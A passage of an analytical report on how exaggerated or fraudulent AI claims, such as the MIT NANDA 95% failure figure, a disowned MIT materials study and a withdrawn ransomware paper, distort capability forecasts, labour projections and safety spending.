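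The sums in the known cases are small. Nate raised about $42 million, GenesisAI raised $5.3 million, and *Criminally Overhyped* (Risk Management Magazine, 2026) puts the alleged fraud at Joonko at $21 million or more. Together that is about $68 million over several years, much of it still only alleged. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) puts companies' spending on generative AI at $30–40 billion, so the three cases come to about 0.2% of that spending.

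The comparison is rough because corporate spending differs from start-up funding, and a complete total for AI investment would be much larger. Even if these cases were only a tenth of the money raised by deception, the share would still be about 2%. iLearningEngines was worth far more than $68 million at its peak, but that was its market value, not money investors had put in. Fraud on this scale could ruin an honest competitor in a small field such as automated checkout, but it is unlikely to have changed total investment in AI unless it made investors distrust the whole industry.

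### The 95% failure rate

*The GenAI Divide* is much better known for its claim that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The report came from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to work together online. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects.

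The 95% seems to come from a chart showing how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The headline figure counts everyone outside the final 5% as a failure, including the 80% who had never piloted a custom tool. Of those who had, a quarter succeeded. Success required users or executives to report a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a positive return alone was not enough. It is unclear from the report whether the percentages describe the 52 organisations, but if they do, 5% is two or three of them. With three successes out of 52, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

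Wharton professor Kevin Werbach wrote that he had read the report several times and still couldn't see where the 95% came from. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes the post in which he demanded that NANDA release its full data or retract the report. Werbach added in that post that failing to prove that most projects fail does not mean that they succeed.

The podcaster Robert Wiblin went further, calling the 95% figure "100% wrong" and arguing that the real findings point in roughly the opposite direction. He is right that a quarter of the pilots succeeded, but three-quarters still had not. He also says that over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT. The claim in the report's text is weaker, that workers at over 90% of the companies did so, though its chart label supports his reading.

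Technology shares sold off on 19 August 2025, with the Nasdaq index falling 1.4%, Nvidia 3.5% and Palantir 9.4% (Fortune, 2025). It is impossible to say how much of this the report caused, since Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, also mentions a warning from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The damage was limited, as the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, ended August down only 0.16%, though the broader S&P 500 rose 3.56% (Fortune, 2025).

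Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, observed that similar findings had not moved markets. In 2023, for example, the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Kahn thought investors in 2025 were looking for a reason to sell, which would explain why they reacted so strongly to a weak statistic. He also noted that NANDA might benefit from the idea that existing tools were failing, but saw no sign that it had skewed its results.

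Later surveys don't settle the question of returns. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. People can feel more productive without raising their company's profits, so this is compatible with many failed pilots, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was useless to 95% of organisations.

### Money as a cause and as evidence

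These mistakes matter to forecasters because investment affects how fast AI improves. If investors give a developer $1 billion because of an exaggerated test score, the score is a poor guide to what the current model can do, but the developer can still spend the money on chips and researchers. The funding can therefore help make a false claim true later. Presto, for example, began piloting a partly automated system only after telling investors that it had eliminated human order-taking.

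The effect on AI as a whole depends on where the money came from and how the firm spends it. Progress slows if the $1 billion would otherwise have gone to a better laboratory, but may speed up if it would have gone into office buildings. Money spent on a hidden call centre or a founder's own shares does not fund AI development. Podolsky's claim that fraud impedes AI development could be wrong in some cases, even where investors lost everything. Unfounded pessimism has the opposite effect if it lasts long enough to stop a developer from raising money. A few bad days on the stock market probably would not do so.

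Forecasters should therefore discount an exaggerated claim as evidence of present ability, but still count the money it raised as a possible source of future ability. They also need to avoid counting the same claim twice. For example, the invoice firm might advertise 95% accuracy, a figure nobody has checked. One fund invests because of the figure, and a second follows the first. A newspaper may then report the firm's rising valuation as a sign that AI is transforming accounting, even though both investments and the report depend on that one figure.

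Valuations of frontier developers are harder to interpret, because they mix judgements about technology with guesses about competition and future profits. Kahn mentions reports in August 2025 that share sales had valued OpenAI at $500 billion, when its monthly revenue had recently reached $1 billion for the first time. At that rate, buyers were paying about 42 times a year's revenue. They clearly expected rapid growth, but a forecaster learns something new about AI from the price only if the buyers had information the forecaster lacked. For example, a fund's investment in Nate would have been real evidence if the fund had first secretly placed fifty orders with the company, but not if it had only read the pitch.

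## How false claims distort capability forecasts

A capability forecast is an estimate of what AI will be able to do by a given date. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Market valuations provide little information about the technology unless the buyers know something the public doesn't, so forecasters rely mostly on six other kinds of evidence, each of which can include false claims.

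### What goes into a forecast

| Input | What a forecaster learns from it | How a false claim gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends | How fast scores rise from one model to the next | A developer publishes only its best run, or trains on the questions |
| Task-length trends | How long a job AI can finish, measured in human working time | A firm states a length but not how often its model fails |
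| Expert surveys | What specialists expect, and when | The specialists believe the same announcements as everyone else |
| Prediction questions | The combined odds from many forecasters | An announcement moves the odds, or even settles the question |
| Productivity studies | How much AI changes real work | Nobody else can see the data |
| Company reports | Sales, staffing and internal results | The company writes them, and few readers can check |

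The simplest forecasts extend the trend in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* extrapolates that by 2030 AI will solve the existing benchmarks on which it is improving. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the accuracy of the scores. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The trends are therefore short, so one inflated score can change them a great deal.

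Experts understand the technology better than outsiders do, but they still learn about many rival models from announcements. The wording of a survey question can also affect their forecasts more than any single false claim. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

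Prediction questions have a different weakness: somebody must decide whether the event has happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an AI Digest survey in which four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. OpenAI's decisions settled three of them, and nobody could score the fourth because the company had dropped that category. Sarma and colleagues add that people with a stake in AI companies may try to move the odds in prediction markets to influence opinion. This is easiest on long-range questions, where few people trade.

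People can get a false impression of AI capabilities even when no company has made a false statement. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents, fascinated many people until security researchers revealed that humans were directing much of the activity. Anyone who had used the agents' conversations to judge how independently AI could act would have overestimated its independence.

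Forecasts based on computing power are less vulnerable to false claims. They project how many chips developers will buy and how efficiently developers will use them, and a false claim about a product doesn't change the number of chips, except by attracting money to buy more. But some of these forecasts also assume a figure for how much AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself, and that figure could come from a fabricated productivity study.

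### What an announcement is worth

Suppose 1,000 firms are trying to build software that can handle invoices without human help. 100 of them succeed, and 90 of those announce it. If the false-claim rate is 5%, 45 of the 900 firms that failed also announce success. That makes 135 announcements, of which 90 are true, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about a firm should believe its announcement with 67% confidence. If the rate is 30%, there are 270 false announcements, and confidence should be only 25%.

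This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an ability is real once a firm has announced it:

P(real | announced) = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prior, the probability before the announcement (10% in the example), a is the chance that a firm announces a real ability (90%), and f is the false-claim rate. The false-claim rate is not the share of announcements that are false. With a rate of 30%, three-quarters of the announcements in the example are false, because far more firms fail than succeed.

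The prior matters as much as the false-claim rate. Once several firms have demonstrated a capability, a forecaster might give another firm a 50% chance of having it. An announcement from that firm then justifies 75% confidence, even if the false-claim rate is 30%. A start-up's claim to have done something nobody else has managed deserves more doubt than the tenth firm's claim to have done something ordinary.

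Nobody knows the actual false-claim rate, and it surely varies. A firm whose product thousands of strangers will test the next morning can't lie as easily as one that shows its software only to investors. Suppose a forecaster reads about Nate and Kubient, decides that AI firms have a false-claim rate of 30%, and applies it to a group of developers whose real rate is 5%. She will give their announcements 25% confidence when she should give them 67%. This error is an example of the credibility discount, and it is as large as the opposite error of treating a group with a 30% rate as if its rate were 5%.

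Repetition causes a further error. Suppose the forecaster has correctly reached 25%, and then a trade magazine reprints the press release. If she treats the article as a second, independent source, she applies the rule again with 25% as her new prior and gets 50%. A third copy takes her to 75%. She should have stayed at 25%, because the magazine would have reprinted the release whether or not it was true.

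An independent source provides much stronger evidence than a reprint. Suppose a tester passes 90% of systems that work and only 5% of those that don't. A pass would raise the forecaster's estimate of the probability that a system works from 25% to 86%, and a failure would lower it to about 3%. Most real sources fall somewhere between a reprint and an independent test. A reporter who has spoken to one former employee adds some evidence, but less than a second investigation would. Double counting can also make forecasters doubt true claims, as when many publications repeated one social media post about Builder.ai's 700 engineers.

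Forecasters can mistake agreement between forecasts for independent confirmation. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Metaculus, a prediction website, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later. Sarma and colleagues regard this agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one method alone. But the methods aren't fully independent, because researchers and amateur forecasters read many of the same benchmark results. Their agreement is still evidence, but it should count for less than two separate findings.

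### How one false number changes a trend

Suppose an independent tester finds that the longest task AI can complete has grown from one hour to four in a year. A forecaster wants to know when it will reach 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. If a developer claims eight hours and the forecaster believes it, the answer changes a lot:

| | True figure | Claimed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the past year | 1 to 4 hours | 1 to 8 hours |
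| Time to double | 6 months | 4 months |
| Doublings left before 128 hours | 5 | 4 |
| Forecast wait | 30 months | 16 months |

The developer exaggerated by a factor of two, or one doubling. If the forecaster had kept the true growth rate and changed only the starting point, the wait would have fallen by six months, to 24. The false number also raised the estimated growth rate, which accounts for the other eight months.

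A developer that always exaggerates by the same factor distorts forecasts less. If it had claimed two hours last year and eight this year, the growth rate would be right, and the forecast would be only six months too early. A longer history also reduces the error. If the true figure had been doubling every six months for three years, the same false eight hours at the end would give a wait of nearly 21 months, much closer to the correct 30.

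A forecaster who never corrects the false number may go from expecting the ability too early to expecting it too late. A year later, the tester publishes the true length, which is now 16 hours. If the forecaster still believes last year's figure of eight hours, they will see one doubling in twelve months and conclude that progress has slowed sharply. At that rate, reaching 128 hours would take another 36 months, when the real wait is 18.

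The best-known real trend of this kind comes from METR, a research group that tests frontier models. It rates tasks in software, cybersecurity and AI research by how long they take a human expert. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the length of tasks AI could handle doubled about every seven months before 2024 and about every four months since. Five doublings would take 35 months at the older rate and 20 at the newer one. That 15-month gap is about as large as the one the invented false claim produced, even though both rates come from honest measurements.

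The required success rate makes a similar difference. By September 2026, the best models could complete tasks of more than 16 hours half the time, but only tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. That is more than a fivefold difference, equal to almost ten months of progress at the recent rate. A company could truthfully advertise "16-hour tasks" and still badly mislead buyers about which tasks to give the model.

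### The materials study that MIT disowned

If AI speeds up research, its effects could compound, because faster research would also produce better AI. Until late 2024 there was little direct evidence of how much AI helped in a working laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to provide that evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented it as the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real industrial research.

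The paper described an experiment in which an unnamed large American firm supposedly gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool that suggested recipes for new materials, in three waves beginning in May 2022. Chance supposedly decided which teams got the tool first, so the paper could compare scientists who had it with those still waiting. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, patent filings rose by 39%, and prototypes using the new materials rose by 17%. The paper also claimed that the weakest third of scientists gained little, while the output of the top tenth rose by 81% because they were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

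A forecast based on the paper would depend on which of its figures was used. If every field of science worked 44% faster, ten years of progress would take about seven. With a 17% speedup, matching the reported rise in prototypes, it would take about eight and a half. After allowing for the cost of the extra work, the paper put the gain in research efficiency at only 13–15%. Even with sound data, the 44% figure would have been a poor guide to how soon new products would appear. The results also came from one laboratory in one field.

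The paper acknowledged guidance from two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that they praised it and that The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited it. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* adds that Nature and The Decoder had also covered it. This attention probably made the result look better tested than it was. Praise from a famous economist shows that he found a paper interesting, and perhaps that he trusted its writer, but not that he had checked the data. Other readers could not ask the firm whether the experiment had happened, because they did not know which firm it was.

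Acemoglu and Autor came to doubt the paper and took their concerns to MIT, which conducted a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that Toner-Rodgers had left the university. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the website hosting it and informed the economics journal considering it for publication. MIT said the announcement was meant to limit the effects of misconduct but, citing student privacy law, did not reveal the review's findings. The public therefore doesn't know whether the experiment took place.

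The paper kept gaining influence during the three months between the review and the announcement. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, summarised it on 27 March. The European Central Bank cited it on 1 April, according to Stanford's list. 80,000 Hours also included the result in the original version of its article, published that March. These readers had no way of knowing that MIT was already investigating. The confidentiality protected a student while MIT examined the allegations, but it also let officials keep using a result that MIT had reason to doubt.

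The Congressional Research Service relied on the paper as one of three examples in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), though not to make a forecast. In the other two examples, AI tools helped less experienced software developers and customer service agents most. The materials study was the only one in which the best workers gained most, and the agency used this contrast to show how much remained unknown about who would benefit.

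The Congressional Research Service issued a revised version dated 16 May, the day of MIT's announcement. It removed the study and added a note saying the study's findings were unreliable. The two remaining examples both pointed to larger gains for less experienced workers, so a legislator who had read only the first version would have had a different idea of which workers AI helps. The revision was quick, but there is no record of how many readers of the original saw it.

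80,000 Hours cited the study in a forecast that AI might match people at most knowledge work by 2030. It presented the roughly 80% gain among top scientists as a sign that AI was already useful in research. A footnote in the current version explains that the organisation removed the study after MIT's investigation. This barely weakened the argument, which rested mainly on growth in computing power, new training methods and METR's task lengths. The article now also cites open mathematics problems that OpenAI's models have solved, which is stronger evidence that AI can contribute to research.

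Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke out partly because the paper was affecting "projections about the effects of AI on science", but didn't name any. Stanford's list of notable citations includes no AI safety report. The documented harm is therefore modest: a misleading briefing to Congress, a false example in an influential article, and press coverage that many people will remember better than the correction. If someone had put the 44% figure into a model of how fast AI will improve itself, the damage could have been much greater.

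A forecaster who believed the paper should return to the view she held before reading it. She should not conclude that AI is no help to materials scientists, because worthless data are not evidence that AI helps or that it doesn't.

### Layoffs that firms attribute to AI

The materials paper also reported that the laboratory had dismissed 3% of its researchers in the study's final month, most of whom were poor at judging the AI's suggestions. The Congressional Research Service repeated this in the first version of its report. But according to the paper, the laboratory hired more people than it dismissed, so a forecaster who counted only the dismissals would have recorded job losses at a growing employer.

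Genuine layoff announcements have the same problem, and employers have a motive to shape the explanation. A company that cuts staff after a bad year can blame falling sales or say that AI has made the workers unnecessary. The second explanation sounds better to investors, and outsiders can rarely tell which is true. Some companies may instead keep quiet about AI to avoid upsetting staff and customers.

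Suppose a bookkeeping firm with 200 clerks loses a quarter of its customers. It dismisses 60 clerks and attributes all the cuts to AI. The lost customers account for 50 of the jobs, leaving ten that the software might have replaced. If the firm then hires eight contractors overseas to correct the software's mistakes, the software has saved the work of two people. A forecaster who believed the announcement would conclude that AI had replaced 30% of the clerks. In a country with a million clerks, that rate would mean 300,000 jobs replaced, while the true rate of 1% would mean 10,000.

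Layoff figures can also understate AI's effect on employment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) mentions a concern that people entering the labour market will find fewer openings. If a bookkeeping firm that used to hire 20 trainees a year now hires none, it has no layoffs to announce, but 20 young people have to look for work elsewhere.

A comparison between similar workers is better evidence than an employer's explanation. The customer service study that stayed in the Congressional briefing compared agents who received an AI assistant early with colleagues who were still waiting for it. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant handled calls as well as agents with six months' experience and no assistant. This shows that the assistant improved agents' work, but not whether the company will need fewer agents or answer more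 calls.

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' approach through case studies of particular occupations. Studying one occupation at a time lets an analyst examine what the workers do and whether demand for that work is growing. A count of layoffs shows neither, so forecasters should treat layoffs attributed to AI as leads to investigate, not as measurements.

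### Have forecasts been too early or too late?

If false claims mostly exaggerate what AI can do, forecasts should predict capabilities too early. Many critics of AI hype believe they do. Others reply that serious forecasts of frontier AI rest on tested results and have more often predicted capabilities too late. Enough predictions have now come due to check both views against the record.

Prominent individuals have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, five of which it had settled by September 2026. Four had failed:

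- Radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.
- AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Of the five predictions, the successful one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five predictions are too few to establish a success rate, and the website deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also gives the same grade to predictions that narrowly missed and predictions that were far off. According to 80,000 Hours, many software engineers found AI coding agents extremely useful by early 2026, only months after people had mocked the idea that 2025 would be the year of agents. The prediction about radiologists, by contrast, was wrong by at least five years.

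Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

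Benjamin Todd has a stake in the answer, since he wrote the original 80,000 Hours article and critics had accused him of believing company hype. But his forecast was among those that proved too slow. He projected that AI would handle six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and METR's figure had passed 16 hours by September.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, has more systematic evidence. In 2022 it asked 169 people, both superforecasters and specialists, to predict developments in several fields. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI later achieved on three benchmarks:

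| Benchmark | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the full analysis of 38 questions, found that both groups of forecasters had overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about every technology. The three failed benchmark forecasts may also not be independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores.

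A panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since 2025 made similar mistakes. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast, although later scores could be lower because the questions change over time.

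In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The survey ran for three weeks, and before it closed METR had measured a new Anthropic model at three hours and six minutes. But the figure was still about three hours in September, so these forecasts may turn out roughly right. METR was also struggling to write new tasks fast enough, which makes the longest task lengths hard to measure.

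### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The AI Digest's survey is a useful test because its 421 forecasters were the people whom hype should have misled most. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They made these predictions for the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
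| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were also nearly exact on a fifth benchmark, of machine-learning research problems. They predicted a score of 1.1, where 1 is the level of a human expert, and the result was 1.13. Overall, they were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so false claims don't seem to have misled them badly.

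OpenAI's o3 score raised the FrontierMath baseline during the survey, but the model OpenAI eventually released scored much lower in Epoch AI's tests. Forecasters who relied on the higher score started from an inflated number, yet their forecasts were still within a percentage point of the result. Their errors may have cancelled out, or progress during the year may have been fast enough to make up the difference.

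Distrust of developers seems to have caused one of the larger errors. Epoch AI read the reasons some forecasters gave for their Cybench predictions and found that many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest their models were dangerous. The forecasters overestimated this reluctance and so predicted a score 20 points too low, though developers may well hide dangerous abilities in other cases.

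Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. But even from the correct total of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters expected would have led to a prediction of only $19.2 billion.

When a developer inflates a model's benchmark score, a forecaster who correctly predicted the model's true ability will seem too pessimistic, which is a serious objection to judging forecasts by these scores. Suppose the true score is 70%, contamination raises the published score to 80%, and the forecaster predicted 70%. Her forecast will look ten points too low even though it was correct. Inflated scores may explain some of the apparent underestimates on older public tests such as MATH and MMLU.

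Contamination cannot explain every case in which AI outpaced forecasts. METR runs its own tests, and its results also outpaced Todd's forecast. Contaminated tests also cannot explain why customers paid AI companies almost twice what the forecasters had expected. For frontier models, the record supports the view that forecasts have usually predicted capabilities later than they arrived.

### Ability and economic effect

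The critics of hype have a better case when the forecast concerns jobs or the economy. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often confuse. An ability first exists in a laboratory, then companies build it into their products and working practices, and later it measurably affects employment or productivity. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread much faster, since people can use it without buying new machinery, but forecasters who expect economic effects as soon as an ability exists in the laboratory will predict them too early.

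Several of the failed predictions made this mistake. A model might read most scans correctly years before a hospital can do without radiologists, who also talk to patients and take responsibility for difficult cases. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about knowledge work in general. Many jobs require months-long projects, coordination with colleagues and high reliability, so a model that can do three-hour tasks 80% of the time can't take over such a job.

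Revenue is a partial exception because it shows that customers find AI valuable, but it measures what they spend, not how much more they produce. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate sceptics predict. It thinks the survey largely supports him, although the revenue figures suggest that usefulness is growing faster than he allows. This part of the record is much weaker because fewer forecasts about economic effects can be checked so far, and they rest on less data.

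False claims are likely to do the most harm to economic forecasts. Independent testers can publish a better figure within weeks if a developer exaggerates a frontier model's ability at mathematics. But if a company such as Presto exaggerates how many order-takers its software has replaced, nobody may publish a correction until a regulator investigates, and a forecaster of restaurant jobs has few other numbers to use.

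Nobody can yet score the longest forecasts. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Metaculus's date is much earlier, about 2033, partly because its definition is easier to meet. An automatic discount for hype would have made most short-term forecasts of AI ability less accurate, though it would have improved several of the predictions about work. That record gives people who distrust AI companies a reason to be cautious about pushing all these dates back.

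## How false claims distort risk assessment and safety priorities

People working on AI safety use capability estimates to judge how likely a harm is, decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and divide money and staff between risks. A false claim can exaggerate or understate a danger, or make a safety product look better than it is.

### From a capability estimate to a safety decision

Criminals use ransomware to encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. A hospital's expected yearly loss from ransomware attacks run by AI is the chance that one succeeds multiplied by the damage. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the hospital's security team estimates how many criminals will try and how often their software will get in. If someone exaggerates the software's success rate fourfold, the hospital's estimated loss also rises fourfold.

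Frontier developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards once a model may have reached one. Whether an error moves an estimate across a threshold therefore matters more than how large the error is. If safeguards start at a test score of 50%, exaggerating a true score of 48% by three percentage points triggers them, while inflating a score from 10% to 40% does not.

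False claims can distort budgets in a similar way. Suppose the hospital has $2 million to spend on safety and must choose between two projects that each cost that much. One would halve its losses from AI-run attacks. The other would halve the $20 million in annual harm from errors in its own clinical software. A successful attack would cost $200 million, and the true chance of one is 5% a year, but a security company falsely claims that it is 20%.

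| | True chance (5%) | Claimed chance (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from attacks | $10 million | $40 million |
| Yearly saving from the defence project | $5 million | $20 million |
| Yearly saving from fixing the software | $10 million | $10 million |
| Better project | Fix the software | Defend against attacks |

If the hospital believes the claim, it saves $5 million instead of $10 million, so the lie costs it $5 million a year.

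The two projects are equally good when the chance of an attack is 10%, so a false claim does damage only if it moves the estimate across that threshold. A claim of 8% would have changed nothing. If the true chance were 15%, the claim of 20% would still be false, but it would lead the hospital to the right project. Moving the money is also harmless if one purchase helps with both problems, as good backups might. And if the board finds another $2 million instead of moving the first, the hospital spends $2 million to save $5 million, which is worthwhile even if the board did it for the wrong reason.

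False claims do the most harm when they lead to changes that are hard to reverse. If a hospital dismisses the people who check its clinical software because of a false claim, it may need years to replace them after somebody exposes the claim.

Dismissing a true claim can also be expensive. If the chance really is 20% and the managers stick to 5%, they will fix the software and save $10 million when they could have saved $20 million. In this example, that mistake costs twice as much as believing a false claim, though other figures would give a different ratio.

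### The paper on AI ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) made a claim much like the security company's, that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023–24. Two of the four authors belonged to a cybersecurity research group at MIT's Sloan business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

The researchers sorted 2,811 recorded incidents by the criminal group responsible. They labelled some groups "AI-enabled" and counted all 2,272 attacks by those groups, 80.83% of the total, as AI-driven. An attack could therefore count without any evidence that AI had played a part in it.

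Eight groups account for all 2,272 attacks, so the result depends on eight labels. LockBit alone had 815. If its label is wrong, the share falls to 52%, and if RansomHub's is wrong as well, it falls to 32%. Some of the labels had very little support. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cited a web page that described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction and not evidence about the previous two years. The source for FunkSec did describe an allegedly AI-powered group, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks, less than 3% of the total. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that ran on conventional code.

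TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the ransomware groups, calling the findings "almost complete nonsense". He said the paper claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group was using AI, and that this was untrue. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the spread of WannaCry in 2017, objected that the paper seemed to count any group that used AI for anything, and that it never explained how its authors knew which groups used AI.

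MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a notice that it was being updated after recent reviews. Michael Siegel, the lead author, told reporters that its main points were that criminals are using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies can prepare. Those points are reasonable but much weaker than the claim that made the paper famous, which included a figure given to two decimal places.

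By then many people had repeated the figure. The four examples below were all based on the same eight labels. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* promoted it as "empirical evidence" that AI underpinned most ransomware campaigns. A speaker told a conference held by Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research group behind the paper, that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to the group's meeting summary. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar also repeated it in *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* (2025), before reporting the withdrawal.

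Nobody has shown that the figure changed a budget. In October 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* used a different statistic, that one in six data breaches that year involved AI-driven attacks. Both figures could in principle be right, since data breaches and ransomware attacks overlap only partly, but a legislator who read the committee's brief would have been much less alarmed than one who read the first figure.

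The accompanying advice probably limited the damage too. *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, Church's article on the business school's website, no longer refers to the paper but still recommends three kinds of defence. One consists largely of automatic patching and other routine maintenance, which helps against any attacker. A company that installed its updates because of a false statistic therefore lost very little, although one that spent its backup budget on AI-specific tools may have lost a lot.

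The kind of attack the paper described eventually happened in late June 2026, about 18 months after the period the paper covered. CyberScoop (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Sysdig had found the attack, the first documented case of an AI agent managing a whole extortion operation, from scouting the network and stealing passwords to encrypting files and delivering the ransom note. The agent did not carry out every step. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, adds that a person was still directing it, and not very skilfully, since the attacker had kept no decryption keys and given no bitcoin address for the ransom.

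Criminals had surely used AI for smaller jobs before then, such as writing phishing emails, so this case doesn't show that the true figure for 2023–24 was zero. A retraction can also mislead. A security manager who concluded from this one that AI-run ransomware was a myth would have been wrong within a year.

### Scanners and summaries that promised safety

Exaggeration is more dangerous when it concerns a safety product, because buyers may drop other precautions. Evolv Technologies sold scanners that supposedly used AI to find weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC said more than 800 American schools used them, and in November 2024 it alleged that Evolv had misrepresented how well they worked. The scanners had flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, but in October 2022 one missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After the stabbing, the school made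 the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

If that rate applied to every pupil, a school of 1,000 would have to search 500 of them each morning. The staff would find almost nothing and would struggle to keep searching carefully.

Suppose a head teacher believes that a scanner catches 95% of knives, but it catches only 50%. She expects 5% of knives to get through, and ten times as many do. If she has also removed guards or metal detectors because of the claim, her school may be less safe than before it bought the scanner. Evolv settled without paying a fine, but agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

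Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that used generative AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals gave it patient data. Hallucinations are things a language model makes up, and Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement and said his investigation had found that the company's error figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain what its measures meant and how it calculated them.

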